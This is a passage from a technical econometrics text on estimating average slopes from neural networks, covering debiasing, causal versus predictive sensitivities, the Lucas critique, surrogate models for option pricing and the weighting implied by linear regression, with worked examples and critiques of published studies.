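Integrating by parts again, this time with $\alpha$ in place of $f$, shows that $E[(\alpha - a)^2] = E[\alpha^2 - 2\,\partial\alpha/\partial x] + E[a^2]$. The last term doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so a network trained to minimise the sample average of $\alpha^2 - 2\,\partial\alpha/\partial x$ will learn $a$. If $x$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v$, for example, then $a = x/v$. Setting $\alpha = cx$ gives an expected loss of $c^2v - 2c$, which is smallest at $c = 1/v$.

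RieszNet has shared layers that feed both an output for $a$ and further layers that predict $y$. It is named after the Riesz representer, the mathematical term for $a$. An extra term in the loss adds a multiple of $a$ to the prediction, with no penalty on that multiple, which pushes the average correction towards zero during training. In a different experiment, on a yes-or-no treatment, training two separate networks instead of sharing layers raised the root mean squared error of the debiased estimate from 0.147 to 0.411.

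To test the average slope, they took 3,640 households from the 2001 US National Household Travel Survey. They kept the real characteristics but drew new petrol prices from a normal distribution and generated consumption from a known equation. Both variables are in logarithms, so the average slope is an average elasticity, and it is about −0.6. In the hardest design, over 1,000 simulated datasets, the results were:

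| estimate | bias | root mean squared error | share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean of the network's slopes | 0.053 | 0.562 | 5.6% |
| mean of $\hat a\,y$ | 0.061 | 0.496 | 91.6% |
| debiased, network | 0.062 | 0.504 | 87.7% |
| debiased, random forest with a final adjustment | −0.082 | 0.327 | 95.3% |

The correction did not reduce the bias here and made the network's estimate only slightly more accurate. It mainly widened the interval. With a typical error of 0.5, a 95% interval around −0.6 runs from about −1.6 to 0.4, so we cannot conclude from these data that people buy less petrol when it costs more. The naive interval would have been much narrower and would almost always have missed the true value. The network's corrected intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and the random forest did better on both accuracy and coverage.

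### When the variable hardly varies

The weight $(x-m)/v$ becomes very large when the controls predict $x$ almost perfectly, because the variance $v$ is then close to zero. Suppose the household that bought 2 gallons less than predicted lives instead where petrol prices are almost uniform, with $v = 0.0004$. If it pays two cents more than expected, its weight is $a = 50$ and its correction is −100 gallons per dollar. A few such households can dominate the average, and a small error in $\hat v$ makes the problem worse.

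Rao and Rojas (2025), in *Predicting Market Troughs*, ran into this problem in daily US stock-market data from 2013 to 2025. They estimated how the probability that a day belongs to a market trough changes with each of many indicators. They used boosted trees and LASSO for the auxiliary regressions and the normal formula for $a$. For one indicator, the volatility of a trend in market illiquidity, a few of the terms were extremely large. The mean of the terms was 0.0010 and the median was 0.0160. They reported the median, with a bootstrap p-value below 0.0001.

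The median protects against outliers, but it doesn't estimate the average slope. In theory the terms have the right mean, but in a skewed distribution the median can be far from it. This is especially serious for a rare outcome. The residual is slightly negative on most days and close to one on the few trough days. Those few days hold most of the information about what goes with a trough, but they barely affect the median. The p-values are also much too small, because the sample contains only seven troughs and the bootstrap resamples 3,068 days as if each were independent evidence.

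A safer response is to estimate a different average. If $x$ is normal given the controls, then

$$\frac{E[(x-m)\,y]}{E[(x-m)^2]} = \frac{E[v\,\partial f/\partial x]}{E[v]},$$

so regressing $y$ on the unexplained part of $x$ gives an average slope that weights each household by how much its price varies. No small number appears in a denominator unless $x$ hardly varies for anyone. The cost is a change of question. If half the households have $v = 0.04$ and a slope of −6, and the other half have $v = 0.0004$ and a slope of −2, the plain average is −4 but the weighted one is −5.96. Klyne and Shah mention other proposals that change the target to avoid estimating $a$. The point also matters for comparisons between models. Rao and Rojas found a coefficient of −0.0608 for the illiquidity indicator in a partly linear model and blamed its linearity for the wrong sign, but such a model also weights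 the days differently.

Economists can also get intervals for an average slope without a network. Girard and Lapenta (2026), in *Average Marginal Effects in One-Step Partially Linear Instrumental Regressions*, use kernel methods, which build the function from smooth bumps centred on the observations, for cases where the variable of interest is related to unrecorded causes of the outcome. They average the fitted slopes with no correction term and prove that the result is approximately normal in large samples. The proof still requires the derivative of the variable's density to be smooth, and $a$ is built mainly from that derivative. They apply the method to samples as small as 117 observations. Because the variance formula is complicated, they use a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights and recomputes the estimate many times. Each recomputation is fast because it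 only requires solving a system of linear equations, whereas a deep network would need retraining for every set of weights.

### Sensitivities that still lack valid intervals

Average slopes for groups work the same way as the overall average if the controls define the group, such as low-income households or long commutes, but not if the variable itself does. For example, the end points matter again for the average slope on income among people earning \$50,000 to \$60,000, because the density of income within the group stops abruptly at both edges. A weight that falls smoothly to zero at the edges solves this.

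A similar correction is available for average interactions. Integrating by parts twice gives $E[\partial^2f/\partial x_1\partial x_2] = E[b f]$, where $b$ is the cross-partial derivative of the joint density of $x_1$ and $x_2$ given the controls, divided by that density. For independent normal variables with mean zero, $b = x_1x_2/(v_1v_2)$. The product of two variances in the denominator makes the estimate noisier than that of an average slope. With ReLU units, the fitted cross-partial is zero almost everywhere, so calculating the first part of the debiased estimate requires a smooth network or a mixed difference.

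Most other quantities in this field have no such formula. The slope for a single borrower has none because no weight with a finite $E[a^2]$ turns a derivative at one point into an average of predictions. The same is true of each point on a partial dependence curve of a continuous variable, so bands drawn from retrained networks show only retraining variation. Average absolute slopes lack a formula because they have a kink at zero, where irrelevant variables lie, and rankings lack one because they change abruptly when two variables are close. The ratio of an average time slope to an average cost slope can have a standard error if the average cost slope is clearly different from zero, but the median value of time across travellers cannot get one this way.

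The theorems also assume independent observations, but economic data are often dependent. The 3.5 billion loan-months in the mortgage study come from far fewer loans, all exposed to the same recessions and interest rate changes. For a variable like national mortgage rates, the effective sample size is closer to the number of months, so a standard error that divides by the square root of 3.5 billion would be far too small.

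## When a sensitivity is a causal or structural effect

Standard errors measure how precisely a network's slopes estimate those of the regression function. Even a perfectly estimated slope can differ from the effect of changing the variable. The standard example is a market, where price and quantity determine each other.

### A perfect fit with the wrong slope

Suppose that for every extra dollar on the price, buyers want one unit less and sellers offer one unit more:

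$$\text{demand: } q = 10 - p + u, \qquad \text{supply: } q = p + v.$$

The shock $u$ shifts demand, as a heatwave does for ice cream, and $v$ shifts supply, as a change in the cost of milk does. The two shocks are independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variance. The price settles where the two quantities are equal, so

$$p = 5 + \frac{u-v}{2}, \qquad q = 5 + \frac{u+v}{2}.$$

| demand shock $u$ | supply shock $v$ | price | quantity |
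|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The average quantity is 5 at every price. A high price can come from strong demand, which raises sales, or from weak supply, which lowers them, and these effects cancel on average because the demand and supply shocks have equal variances. Since $E[u|p] = p-5$, $E[q|p] = 10 - p + (p-5) = 5$.

A network trained on enough of these prices and quantities learns the flat line, so its slope is zero everywhere. No other forecast based on price has a lower squared error. Yet if the government fixed the price at \$6 instead of \$5, buyers would want one unit less on average. Neither more data nor an average of a hundred networks would reveal this, and the debiased estimate would have a narrow confidence interval around zero.

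With unequal variances, the slope of the regression function is $(\sigma_u^2-\sigma_v^2)/(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2)$. It can range from −1, the slope of demand, to 1, the slope of supply, and it equals the slope of demand only if demand never shifts.

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, describe this divide as one between prediction, which machine learning is built for, and parameter estimation, which is the goal of much of economics. Economists shorten this to $\hat y$ versus $\hat\beta$. The econometrician Francis Diebold had already objected to the shorthand in a blog post, *machine learning vs econometrics i* (2016). He argued that both fields predict, but machine learning predicts the outcome of a new person with given characteristics, while much of econometrics predicts how a person's outcome would change after an intervention. The market example supports his view, because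 the forecast of 5 units and the forecast of one unit less are both predictions and differ only in why the price is \$6. The distinction Mullainathan and Spiess draw still matters when the question isn't causal, since a network can predict well and have poor slopes.

Others reply that prediction can help with estimation. QuantEcon's *Machine Learning in Economics*, an online course, presents machine learning as an automatic way to choose how the control variables enter an equation. The debiased estimate goes further and computes a parameter from two predictions. Both uses assume that the data include the right controls.

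### What can go wrong with the controls

States choose their own minimum wages, and Athey and Imbens use this as an example of an omitted variable in a Journal of Economic Perspectives (2017) article on policy evaluation. States with a high cost of living tend to set higher minimum wages, and they may also differ in employment for other reasons. To put invented numbers on it, let employment, in per cent, be $y = 60 - w + 3c$, where $w$ is the minimum wage in dollars and $c$ is the cost of living. States set $w = 10 + c + e$, where $c$ and $e$ are independent and normal with variance 1. An extra dollar lowers employment by one point, but a network that sees only the minimum wage learns

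$$E[y|w] = 60 - w + 3\cdot\frac{w-10}{2} = 45 + 0.5w,$$

which has the wrong sign. A network with both inputs finds the correct slope of −1.

Controlling for the cost of living is not always enough in a linear regression. Suppose that the minimum wage and employment both depend on $c^2$ instead of $c$, so that unusually cheap and unusually expensive states resemble each other, and that $e$ has the same variance as $c^2$. Since $c$ and $c^2$ are uncorrelated, a regression on $w$ and $c$ still gives 0.5. QuantEcon notes that approximating the controls' influence poorly also causes omitted-variable bias. A network with $c$ as an input can learn the square and recover −1, but it cannot correct for a cause that nobody recorded.

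Adding controls can also make a sensitivity a worse estimate of a causal effect, particularly when the variable of interest affects those controls. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2021) gives an example with 398 car models from 1970 to 1982. Japanese cars had much better gas mileage than American ones, but their engines were also much smaller, averaging 103 cubic inches against 246. (The paper gives these figures in cubic centimetres, which would be far too small for cars.) When Zhao and Hastie held engine size and the other characteristics fixed, the mileage advantage became small. That small gap is the right one for comparing cars of the same design, but the whole difference between the two countries' cars is the large gap. Similarly, the mortgage network's inputs include each borrower's recent late payments. Unemployment may have caused some of those, so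 the slope for unemployment leaves out any damage that already shows in the payment record.

The problem is worse when a control depends on both the variable of interest and an unrecorded cause of the outcome. Suppose that hours of training $x$ have no effect on wages, that wages equal ability $a$, and that a supervisor's rating is $m = x + a$. A network given $x$ and $m$ predicts wages exactly, because $a = m - x$. Its slope on training is −1, because among workers with the same rating, those with more training must have less ability. Leaving out the rating would make the predictions much worse but correct the slope.

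Even a control fixed long before the treatment can bias the slope. Let $x = a$, $m = a + b$ and $y = b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and unrecorded. Here $x$ affects neither $m$ nor $y$, but $y = m - x$ again, so the slope on $x$ with $m$ held fixed is −1 instead of zero. Zhao and Hastie include a diagram of this kind to show that some obvious controls are not enough and that others must be added.

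The predicted variable can also be a cause of the input rather than its effect. Zhao and Hastie imagine a teacher who estimates how long students studied from their grades. If each hour adds 5 points, hours have a standard deviation of 2, and other influences on the grade have a standard deviation of 10, the regression of hours on grade has a slope of 0.1 hours per point. The teacher can reasonably use this slope to estimate study time, but giving a student ten extra points would not add an hour to the time already spent studying.

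Finally, the data may lack the comparison needed to answer the question. Suppose a shop always charges \$3 in summer and \$4 in winter, and sells 100 units a week in summer and 120 in winter. Even if the season is recorded and nothing else affects sales, the price effect is still unknown. A price effect of −10 units per dollar with a winter effect of 30 units fits the data exactly, as does a price effect of +20 with no winter effect. This is the collinear example from the section on curves, applied to a policy question. Charging \$4 in a few randomly chosen summer weeks would separate the two effects.

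### When partial dependence is an effect

Zhao and Hastie begin with a coincidence. Friedman's partial dependence has exactly the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observational data. The reason is short. Let $Y(x)$ be the outcome a case would have if somebody set its variable to $x$, and let $z$ be the controls. Then

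$$E[Y(x)] = E_z\big[E[Y(x)\,|\,z]\big] = E_z\big[E[Y(x)\,|\,x,z]\big] = E_z\big[E[y\,|\,x,z]\big] = PD(x).$$

The second equality is the causal assumption that, among cases with the same controls, those with the value $x$ do not differ from the rest in their potential outcomes. The third uses only the fact that the observed outcome of a case with the value $x$ is $Y(x)$. The formula also requires cases with the value $x$ at every value of the controls, which the shop's data lack. The last expression is the partial dependence of the true regression function, so the network has to be close to that function.

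Pearl's criterion states the causal assumption as conditions on a diagram with arrows from causes to consequences. None of the controls may be a consequence of $x$, directly or through other variables. The controls must also block every "back-door" path, a chain of arrows that connects $x$ to the outcome and has an arrow pointing into $x$, as the chain through the cost of living does. The diagram has to come from knowledge of how the data arose, because nobody can verify it from the fit.

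Under the same conditions, $f(x,z) = E[Y(x)|z]$, so the sensitivities are also causal. The average sensitivity is then the average effect of raising everyone's $x$ slightly from its current value. The slope of the partial dependence curve at \$5 is the effect of a small rise if everyone were already paying \$5, which can differ from the average sensitivity. An individual curve is the average response of all people with the same recorded characteristics, and a particular person may respond very differently.

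The conditions have to hold for each variable separately, so a table of average sensitivities for all of a network's inputs is rarely causal in every row. In the minimum-wage example, a network with both inputs has a slope of −1 for the minimum wage and 3 for the cost of living. The −1 is the effect of the minimum wage on employment. But a higher cost of living also raises the minimum wage, so the total effect of the cost of living on employment is $3 - 1 = 2$.

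Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to house prices in 506 areas around Boston to study how much people pay for clean air. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded characteristics and that these block every back-door path. In three tree-based models, partial dependence was roughly flat until nitric oxides reached about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then dropped. They leave open whether the drop is causal. One could question the first assumption, because the controls include the share of poorer residents, and dirty air may drive richer households away. Homes further from the main employment centres cost more on average, but the curves that hold other characteristics fixed fall with distance, mostly close to the centres.

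"Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models" concludes that a causal reading requires a good predictive model, a causal diagram and a suitable plot, and that it should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study. That seems right, but the diagram is much harder to obtain than the other two, since software supplies the model and the plot and researchers usually have no diagram.

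The study of stock-market troughs falls far short of these conditions. Rao and Rojas call their debiased average slopes the "causal drivers" of troughs. Their indicators include volatility, order flow and the ratio of put to call options, all measured up to and including the day in question. Falling prices move these indicators within hours, and the indicators also move each other, so a control such as volatility may be a consequence of liquidity, whose effect they want to estimate. Their sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded common cause would have to be to overturn a result, which helps with omitted variables but not with reverse causation. They also credit their flexible model with correcting spurious causal conclusions from the linear one. But flexibility corrects only errors of functional form, and the market example had no such errors.

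### Instruments and thresholds

In the market, no recorded control can make the price unrelated to demand shocks, because the shocks help to set the price. An instrument gets around this. It is a variable that moves the price, is unrelated to the unrecorded causes of demand, and affects the quantity demanded only through the price. Suppose sellers pay a tax of $s$ dollars per unit, so supply becomes $q = p - s + v$, and the tax varies for reasons unrelated to demand. Then

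$$p = \frac{10 + s + u - v}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{10 - s + u + v}{2}.$$

A dollar of tax raises the price by 50 cents and lowers the quantity by half a unit. Dividing the change in quantity by the change in price gives −1, the slope of demand.

It is no use to give the tax to the network as one more input. The regression function becomes $E[q|p,s] = 5 - s/2$, and its slope in the price is still zero. The estimation itself has to change. If demand is a curve $g(p)$ plus a shock, the researcher looks for the $g$ that satisfies

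$$E[q\,|\,s] = E[g(p)\,|\,s]$$

at every level of the tax. The right side averages the curve over all the prices that occur at that tax, so training $g$ on prices and quantities with the usual squared error gives the wrong answer. The instrument also has to vary enough. With two tax levels, the equation supplies one difference in quantity, which is enough for a straight line and not for a curve. The kernel estimator of Girard and Lapenta from the previous section is designed for problems of this kind.

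A rule with a threshold can also identify a causal effect. Athey and Imbens describe data on 70,831 third-graders in Chicago, where children who scored below 2.75 in reading or mathematics had to attend summer school. Children just above and just below the line are nearly alike, so a jump in later scores at the line measures the effect of the programme. Fitting a straight line on each side gives a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.02. Comparing the average scores on the two sides gives −0.15, because the children below the line were weaker to begin with. The effect is a jump in the regression function, which a smooth network would blur, and the network's slope on the earlier score would not measure it.

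### The G7 study

In a panel-data paper accepted by *Econometric Reviews* in 2026, Chronopoulos and colleagues read slopes from a network in two applications where most of these problems occur. They trained a single ReLU network on the G7 countries together and compared it with a separate network for each country, a linear model of all seven, and a benchmark that forecasts each series from its own last value. The table gives the lowest and highest error across the seven countries, relative to the benchmark.

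| | Covid cases, 7 days ahead | Covid cases, 21 days ahead | inflation, 1 quarter ahead | inflation, 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pooled network | 0.66–0.97 | 0.26–0.43 | 0.44–1.08 | 0.44–1.24 |
| separate networks | 2.35–3.22 | 0.62–1.12 | 0.51–0.87 | 0.50–0.83 |
| linear panel model | 0.66–1.03 | 0.48–1.33 | 0.91–1.11 | 1.00–1.01 |

The Covid forecasts cover February 2021 to December 2022, and the inflation forecasts cover 2007 to 2024. Pooling clearly helped. For inflation, the pooled network's error was at least a third lower than the benchmark's everywhere except Japan, where inflation stayed lower after the pandemic. The Covid gains are less certain because the benchmark is very poor at 21 days, and the improvement on it was significant at the 5% level only for Germany and Japan. At seven days, the linear model beat the pooled network in both countries.

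To study lockdowns, Chronopoulos and colleagues added the Oxford stringency index as an input. The index combines nine kinds of measure, such as school closures and limits on gatherings. They tested for Granger causality, meaning whether past values of one variable improve forecasts of another. Adding the overall index improved seven-day-ahead forecasts only for France and Japan, and it raised the error for the United States by 31%. Using the nine measures as separate inputs reduced errors for every country at every horizon, by 3% to 17%. They conclude that policy was effective.

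A variable can improve a forecast without causing the outcome. Umbrella sales in the morning improve a forecast of rain in the afternoon, but they don't cause the rain. Similarly, when governments close schools because they expect infections to rise, the closures can predict infections whether or not they prevent any. A lower forecast error also does not indicate the direction of the relationship.

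On average, a stricter index was associated with lower forecast cases, and the association was stronger two and three weeks ahead than one week ahead. School closures had the most strongly negative slopes in Italy. In the United Kingdom their slope was positive early in the pandemic, which would imply that closing schools spread the virus if read causally. Workplace closures had negative slopes after a week in Canada and the United Kingdom and mixed ones later. The slopes on school closures were much smaller after January 2022, and Chronopoulos and colleagues interpret the general decline as restrictions losing their effect as immunity rose.

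This reading has some support. The network controls for recent cases, the reproduction rate, the share of positive tests and vaccinations, which made up much of the information governments looked at. Policy enters with a lag, so next week's cases cannot have directly caused this week's closures. A delay of two to three weeks is also about what we would expect, given the time it takes people to fall ill, get tested and appear in the statistics.

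The lag does not remove a common cause, though. Officials may have seen a new variant abroad or hospital wards filling, and the data include neither. If raising stringency by one unit cuts cases by one, but officials raise it by one unit whenever they privately expect two more cases, the measured slope will be well above −1 and can be positive. This would explain the British result even if closing schools did no harm. The paper's appendix also describes governments as tightening when cases rise, but it gives this as the reason for a negative correlation between cases and stringency, when it would produce a positive one. The correlation, about −0.2 across the seven countries, more likely arises because cases peaked in 2022, the year most of these governments lifted their restrictions.

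There are two further reasons to doubt the decline over time. First, stringency and the number of booster doses have a correlation of −0.78, so the data contain few cases of strict rules in a highly vaccinated country or loose rules in an unvaccinated one. Second, the units of the slopes changed, because Chronopoulos and colleagues rescaled each variable in every estimation window to run from 0 at its minimum to 1 at its maximum, and plotted the slopes on that scale. (They call this rank-normalising, but the formula uses no ranks and is sensitive to extreme values.) If Omicron raised a country's record for daily cases fivefold, a policy that prevented the same number of cases as before would have a slope only a fifth as large. This rescaling may explain part of the apparent loss of effectiveness in 2022.

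On the same scale, the steepest slopes on the overall index are around −0.1. At that slope, moving from the loosest to the strictest policy on record would lower forecast cases by about a tenth of their range, roughly the size of the pooled network's typical error three weeks ahead. Chronopoulos and colleagues give no confidence bands because they say no rigorous method exists for them in this setting. They also re-estimated the network with every extra week of data, so changes in the slopes over time partly reflect retraining, although they smoothed the plots over sixty days.

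The second application concerns the Phillips curve, the idea that inflation falls when unemployment rises. The slope of next quarter's forecast inflation with respect to unemployment was positive early in the 2008 financial crisis, contrary to the Phillips curve. It was strongly negative in the aftermath of the crisis, often negative in the quiet decade that followed, and positive again in the first years after the pandemic. Chronopoulos and colleagues call the relationship highly unstable and suggest that supply shocks mattered more than unemployment in the recent inflation.

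A Phillips curve that never moves can produce the same reversal. Let inflation be $\pi = -n + s$, where $n$ is unemployment (as a deviation from normal) and $s$ is a supply shock such as a jump in energy prices. Let the central bank fight inflation by cooling the economy, so that $n = \pi - d$, where $d$ is a demand shock. Solving the two equations gives $\pi = (d+s)/2$ and $n = (s-d)/2$. With independent normal shocks, the regression function has the slope

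$$\frac{\sigma_s^2-\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2}.$$

The fitted slope is −0.6 if demand shocks have four times the variance of supply shocks and +0.6 if the ratio is reversed, although the Phillips curve has a slope of −1 in both cases. As in the market example, the slope depends on which shocks dominate. This fits the history fairly well, since the financial crisis was mainly a collapse of demand and the pandemic disrupted supply. The study forecasts one quarter ahead, but shocks that last several quarters would have a similar effect.

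Chronopoulos and colleagues caution that their model is reduced-form, unlike epidemiological models that make strong assumptions to support causal claims. They also warn against over-interpreting slopes on policies that moved together. Yet they present the Covid slopes under the title "Policy Effectiveness" and report declining effectiveness as a finding in the abstract. The caveat is correct, so the slopes don't support that finding, though they are informative about what the network used to make good forecasts. To learn whether closing schools worked, one would need closures that happened for reasons unrelated to expected infections. School holidays fixed years in advance come close, although families also travel more during holidays.

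### Slopes that change when policy changes

A causal slope can still be a poor guide to policy. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the qualities that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for comparing policies. The large macroeconomic models of the time had the form $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$, where $x_t$ includes policy and $\theta$ is a set of estimated parameters. Economists simulated alternative policies by changing $x$ and holding $F$ and $\theta$ fixed. But $F$ and $\theta$ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect policy to be, so a new policy changes the equation. Lucas was explicit that this problem remains even without estimation error, when the researcher knows the true equation before the change, as an economist with a perfect network would.

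Lucas's simplest example is consumption. Households spend a fraction $k$ of their permanent income, a discounted average of what they expect to earn, with discount factor $\delta$. Actual income has a part that drifts permanently and a part that is gone by next year. The best forecast of every future year's income is then the same weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each year back. Consumption is

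$$c_t = k\Big[(1-\delta)\,y_t + \delta(1-\lambda)\sum_{j\ge 0}\lambda^j y_{t-j}\Big] + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial y_t} = k(1-\delta\lambda).$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how large permanent changes in income are relative to temporary ones. With $k = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.95$, if the two kinds of change have equal variance, $\lambda$ is 0.38 and households spend 57 cents of an extra dollar. If permanent changes have a hundredth of the variance of temporary ones, $\lambda$ is 0.90 and households spend 13 cents.

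Suppose that a network learns the slope of 0.57 exactly, and the government then starts handing out and withdrawing temporary tax rebates every year. Most changes in income become temporary, households learn this, and the slope falls to 0.13. The network's forecast of the extra spending is then more than four times the actual amount. An experiment would not necessarily help. If researchers gave randomly chosen households a cheque that everyone knew to be a one-off, they would correctly find an effect of $k(1-\delta)$, or 4.5 cents per dollar, but a tax cut that everyone knew to be permanent would raise spending by 90 cents per dollar.

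A sensitivity is structural with respect to a kind of policy change if it stays the same after the change. In the example, $k$ and $\delta$ are structural because they describe households' preferences, but the slope on income is not, because it also depends on how income behaves. Whether a slope is structural depends on the policy. The slope of 0.57 is a good guide to spending after an ordinary pay rise, as long as the pattern of pay rises stays the same.

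Zhao and Hastie recount a medical case with the same logic. An algorithm trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the pattern to justify sending asthmatics home, the pattern would have disappeared.

Lucas also explained that forecasters do well anyway because they refit their equations often, ignore old data and adjust the constants after recent errors, which keeps their models in line with drifting parameters. The G7 networks are also refitted as new data arrive. Their slopes on unemployment change over time, as Lucas would have expected of a relationship that depends on policy and expectations. Good forecasts from such a model are not evidence that its slopes would stay the same under a new policy.

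How much the critique matters in a given case is an empirical question. Many applied economists work as if it matters little, and they may often be right. When a central bank raises interest rates by a quarter point, as it has dozens of times before, people have little reason to form expectations differently. The critique matters more when a policy is new, lasting or widely announced, and those are also the policies on which governments most want advice.

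### Networks fitted to a solved model

Some networks in economics never see data from the world. Economists train them on the solutions of an economic model, to stand in for a calculation that takes too long to repeat thousands of times. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, illustrates such surrogates with the Black–Scholes formula, which gives the price of an option, a contract to buy a share later at a fixed price. The steps are:

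1. Choose ranges for the five inputs: the share price, the date, the volatility of the share, the interest rate and the price fixed in the contract.
2. Draw many combinations that cover these ranges evenly.
3. Calculate the option price for each combination from the formula.
4. Train a network on the results by ordinary squared error.

One backward pass then gives the sensitivities of the option's price, known in finance as the "Greeks". The formula's derivatives are already known, so this is only a demonstration, but the same steps work for models that take seconds or hours to solve. Scheidegger reports that surrogates for complicated option-pricing models are typically a thousand to ten thousand times faster.

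When a network is trained on solutions of a structural model, the problems of this section mostly disappear. The researcher chooses the inputs, so no hidden cause links them to the outcome, and the outcome cannot influence them. The design covers the chosen ranges, including combinations that never occur in markets. This is like a randomised experiment inside the model, so the network's slopes match the model's own, up to approximation error. That error can still distort the slopes, but the researcher can check it by computing more solutions or by comparing the slopes with the model's own derivatives.

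*Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) shows how precise the check can be. In its model, volatility changes over time and responds differently to good and bad news. Pricing options in this model normally requires simulating millions of share-price paths. The network instead learns the distribution of the share's final return as a mixture of bell curves, so a formula gives prices and Greeks. The network is trained on simulations, and their random noise sets a minimum for its measured error. The paper calculates this minimum, and the network's error is within 10% of it for ten million simulated paths. The network prices a set of options about 400,000 times faster than simulation of the same accuracy.

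Surrogates can also address the Lucas critique. Scheidegger treats the model's parameters as additional inputs, alongside variables such as income or the share price. A surrogate for the consumption model could take the relative variance of permanent and temporary income changes as an input. Its slope on income would then fall from 0.57 to 0.13 when that relative variance changes, because the training data come from a model in which households adapt. The network's slopes with respect to $k$ and $\delta$ also help find the parameter values that best match real data.

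All of this depends on the model, and a model's slope can differ from one estimated from market data. For a hypothetical one-year call option with the share and strike prices both at \$100, a volatility of 20% and an interest rate of zero, the Black–Scholes price rises by 54 cents when the share price rises by a dollar. It also rises by about 40 cents for each percentage point of volatility. In real markets, volatility tends to fall when shares rise. If it falls by half a point per dollar, a network fitted to traded prices without volatility as an input learns a slope of about 34 cents. The 54 cents is the effect of the share price in the model with volatility held fixed, but a trader who wants to offset the usual daily losses on the option would do better with the 34-cent slope.

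## Choosing the functional form in advance

Most applied economists still write down the equation themselves and use the data only to estimate a few parameters. Sirignano and colleagues object to this with a small example. Fitting a straight line by least squares to data from $y = x^2$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, gives an intercept of 1/3 and a slope of zero. They argue that this suggests $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, when a neural network would have found a strong relationship. The zero is the correct average signed slope, but it doesn't show how steep the curve is because positive and negative slopes cancel.

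### What a straight line estimates

Least squares chooses the line closest to the regression function $m(x) = E[y|x]$, on average over the values of $x$ in the data. Statisticians call this line the best linear approximation. It depends on the whole sample, so it changes when the sample does. For $y=x^2$ with evenly spread $x$, its slope is 0 on $[-1,1]$, 1 on $[0,1]$ and 2 on $[0,2]$. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, argued against the common belief that the line is a Taylor expansion, which would match the curve's height and slope at one point.

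The coefficient is also a weighted average of the curve's slopes, and the weights follow from a short calculation. Write $m(x)$ as its starting value plus all its slopes up to $x$, put this into the formula for the coefficient, and change the order of integration:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\,m(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \int m'(t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{E\big[(x-\bar{x})\,\mathbb{1}(x>t)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

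Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, credits this result to Shlomo Yitzhaki (1996). The weights are never negative and add up to one. They peak at the mean of $x$ and fall to zero at both ends of its range.

For $x$ spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, $w(t) = \tfrac34(1-t^2)$, so a slope in the middle counts one and a half times as much as in a plain average, and a slope at the edge hardly counts. For a normal $x$, the weights equal the density, which is why the coefficient matched the average slope earlier. When $x$ is skewed, the two can differ. Suppose income, measured in multiples of its mean, has an exponential distribution, and spending on some good is $1-e^{-x}$, which levels off as income rises. The weights are $te^{-t}$, the density times income, so people with above-average incomes get more weight than their share of the population. The average slope is 0.5, but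 the regression coefficient is 0.25.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes the same coefficient without calculus, as a weighted average of the slopes of the lines through every pair of observations. The weights are proportional to the squared horizontal distance between the two points, so two people with very different incomes influence the result far more than two people with similar ones.

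Tests and confidence intervals from a linear regression can also be valid when the equation is wrong. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) explains that, in large samples, they remain valid for the coefficients of the best linear approximation if the standard errors allow for the misfit. Those coefficients are well defined, but they may not be what a researcher wants to estimate.

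### The same coefficient with controls

With controls $z$ in the equation, the averaging works only if $x$ itself is linearly related to the controls. Let $\mu(z) = E[x|z]$, and let $\Delta(z)$ be the part of $\mu(z)$ that a linear function of the controls cannot capture. Kunievsky shows that

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\,x-\mu(z))}{E[\mathrm{Var}(x|z)]+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\,\Delta)}{E[\mathrm{Var}(x|z)]+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}.$$

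If $\Delta = 0$, the second term disappears, and the first is a weighted average of slopes that gives more weight to groups in which $x$ varies more. Otherwise the first term shrinks towards zero and the second adds a bias, unless the outcome equation is linear.

The minimum-wage example from the previous section shows both problems. With $w = 10 + c^2 + e$ and $y = 60 - w + 3c^2$, the regression controls for $c$ but not for $c^2$, and both $c^2$ and $e$ have variance 2. The first term is $-2/4 = -0.5$, half the true slope of −1. The second is $4/4 = 1$. Their sum, the estimated coefficient, is 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

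Kunievsky advises researchers to worry more about how the variable of interest depends on the controls than about how the outcome does. This is useful because many researchers check only the outcome equation. He also proves that, if the noise has constant variance, the weighting of the slopes that linear regression uses can be estimated at least as precisely as any other well-behaved weighting. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) studies an alternative that weights groups by their size.

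### Flexible forms and how they misbehave

A researcher who suspects a curve can add terms to the equation. For the data from $y=x^2$, a regression on $x$ and $x^2$ gives the slope $2x$ exactly, so the example shows the flaw in one particular line but little about choosing a form in advance. Splines join short polynomials at chosen points, so the curve can bend in one region without changing elsewhere. Products of variables represent interactions. Sirignano and colleagues recount that earlier mortgage studies variously squared the age of the loan, sorted loan-to-value ratios into brackets and added a few products. Researchers had to think of each of these terms. Including every possible term is impossible with many variables, since a spline with ten terms per variable needs 100,000 terms to cover all the interactions among five.

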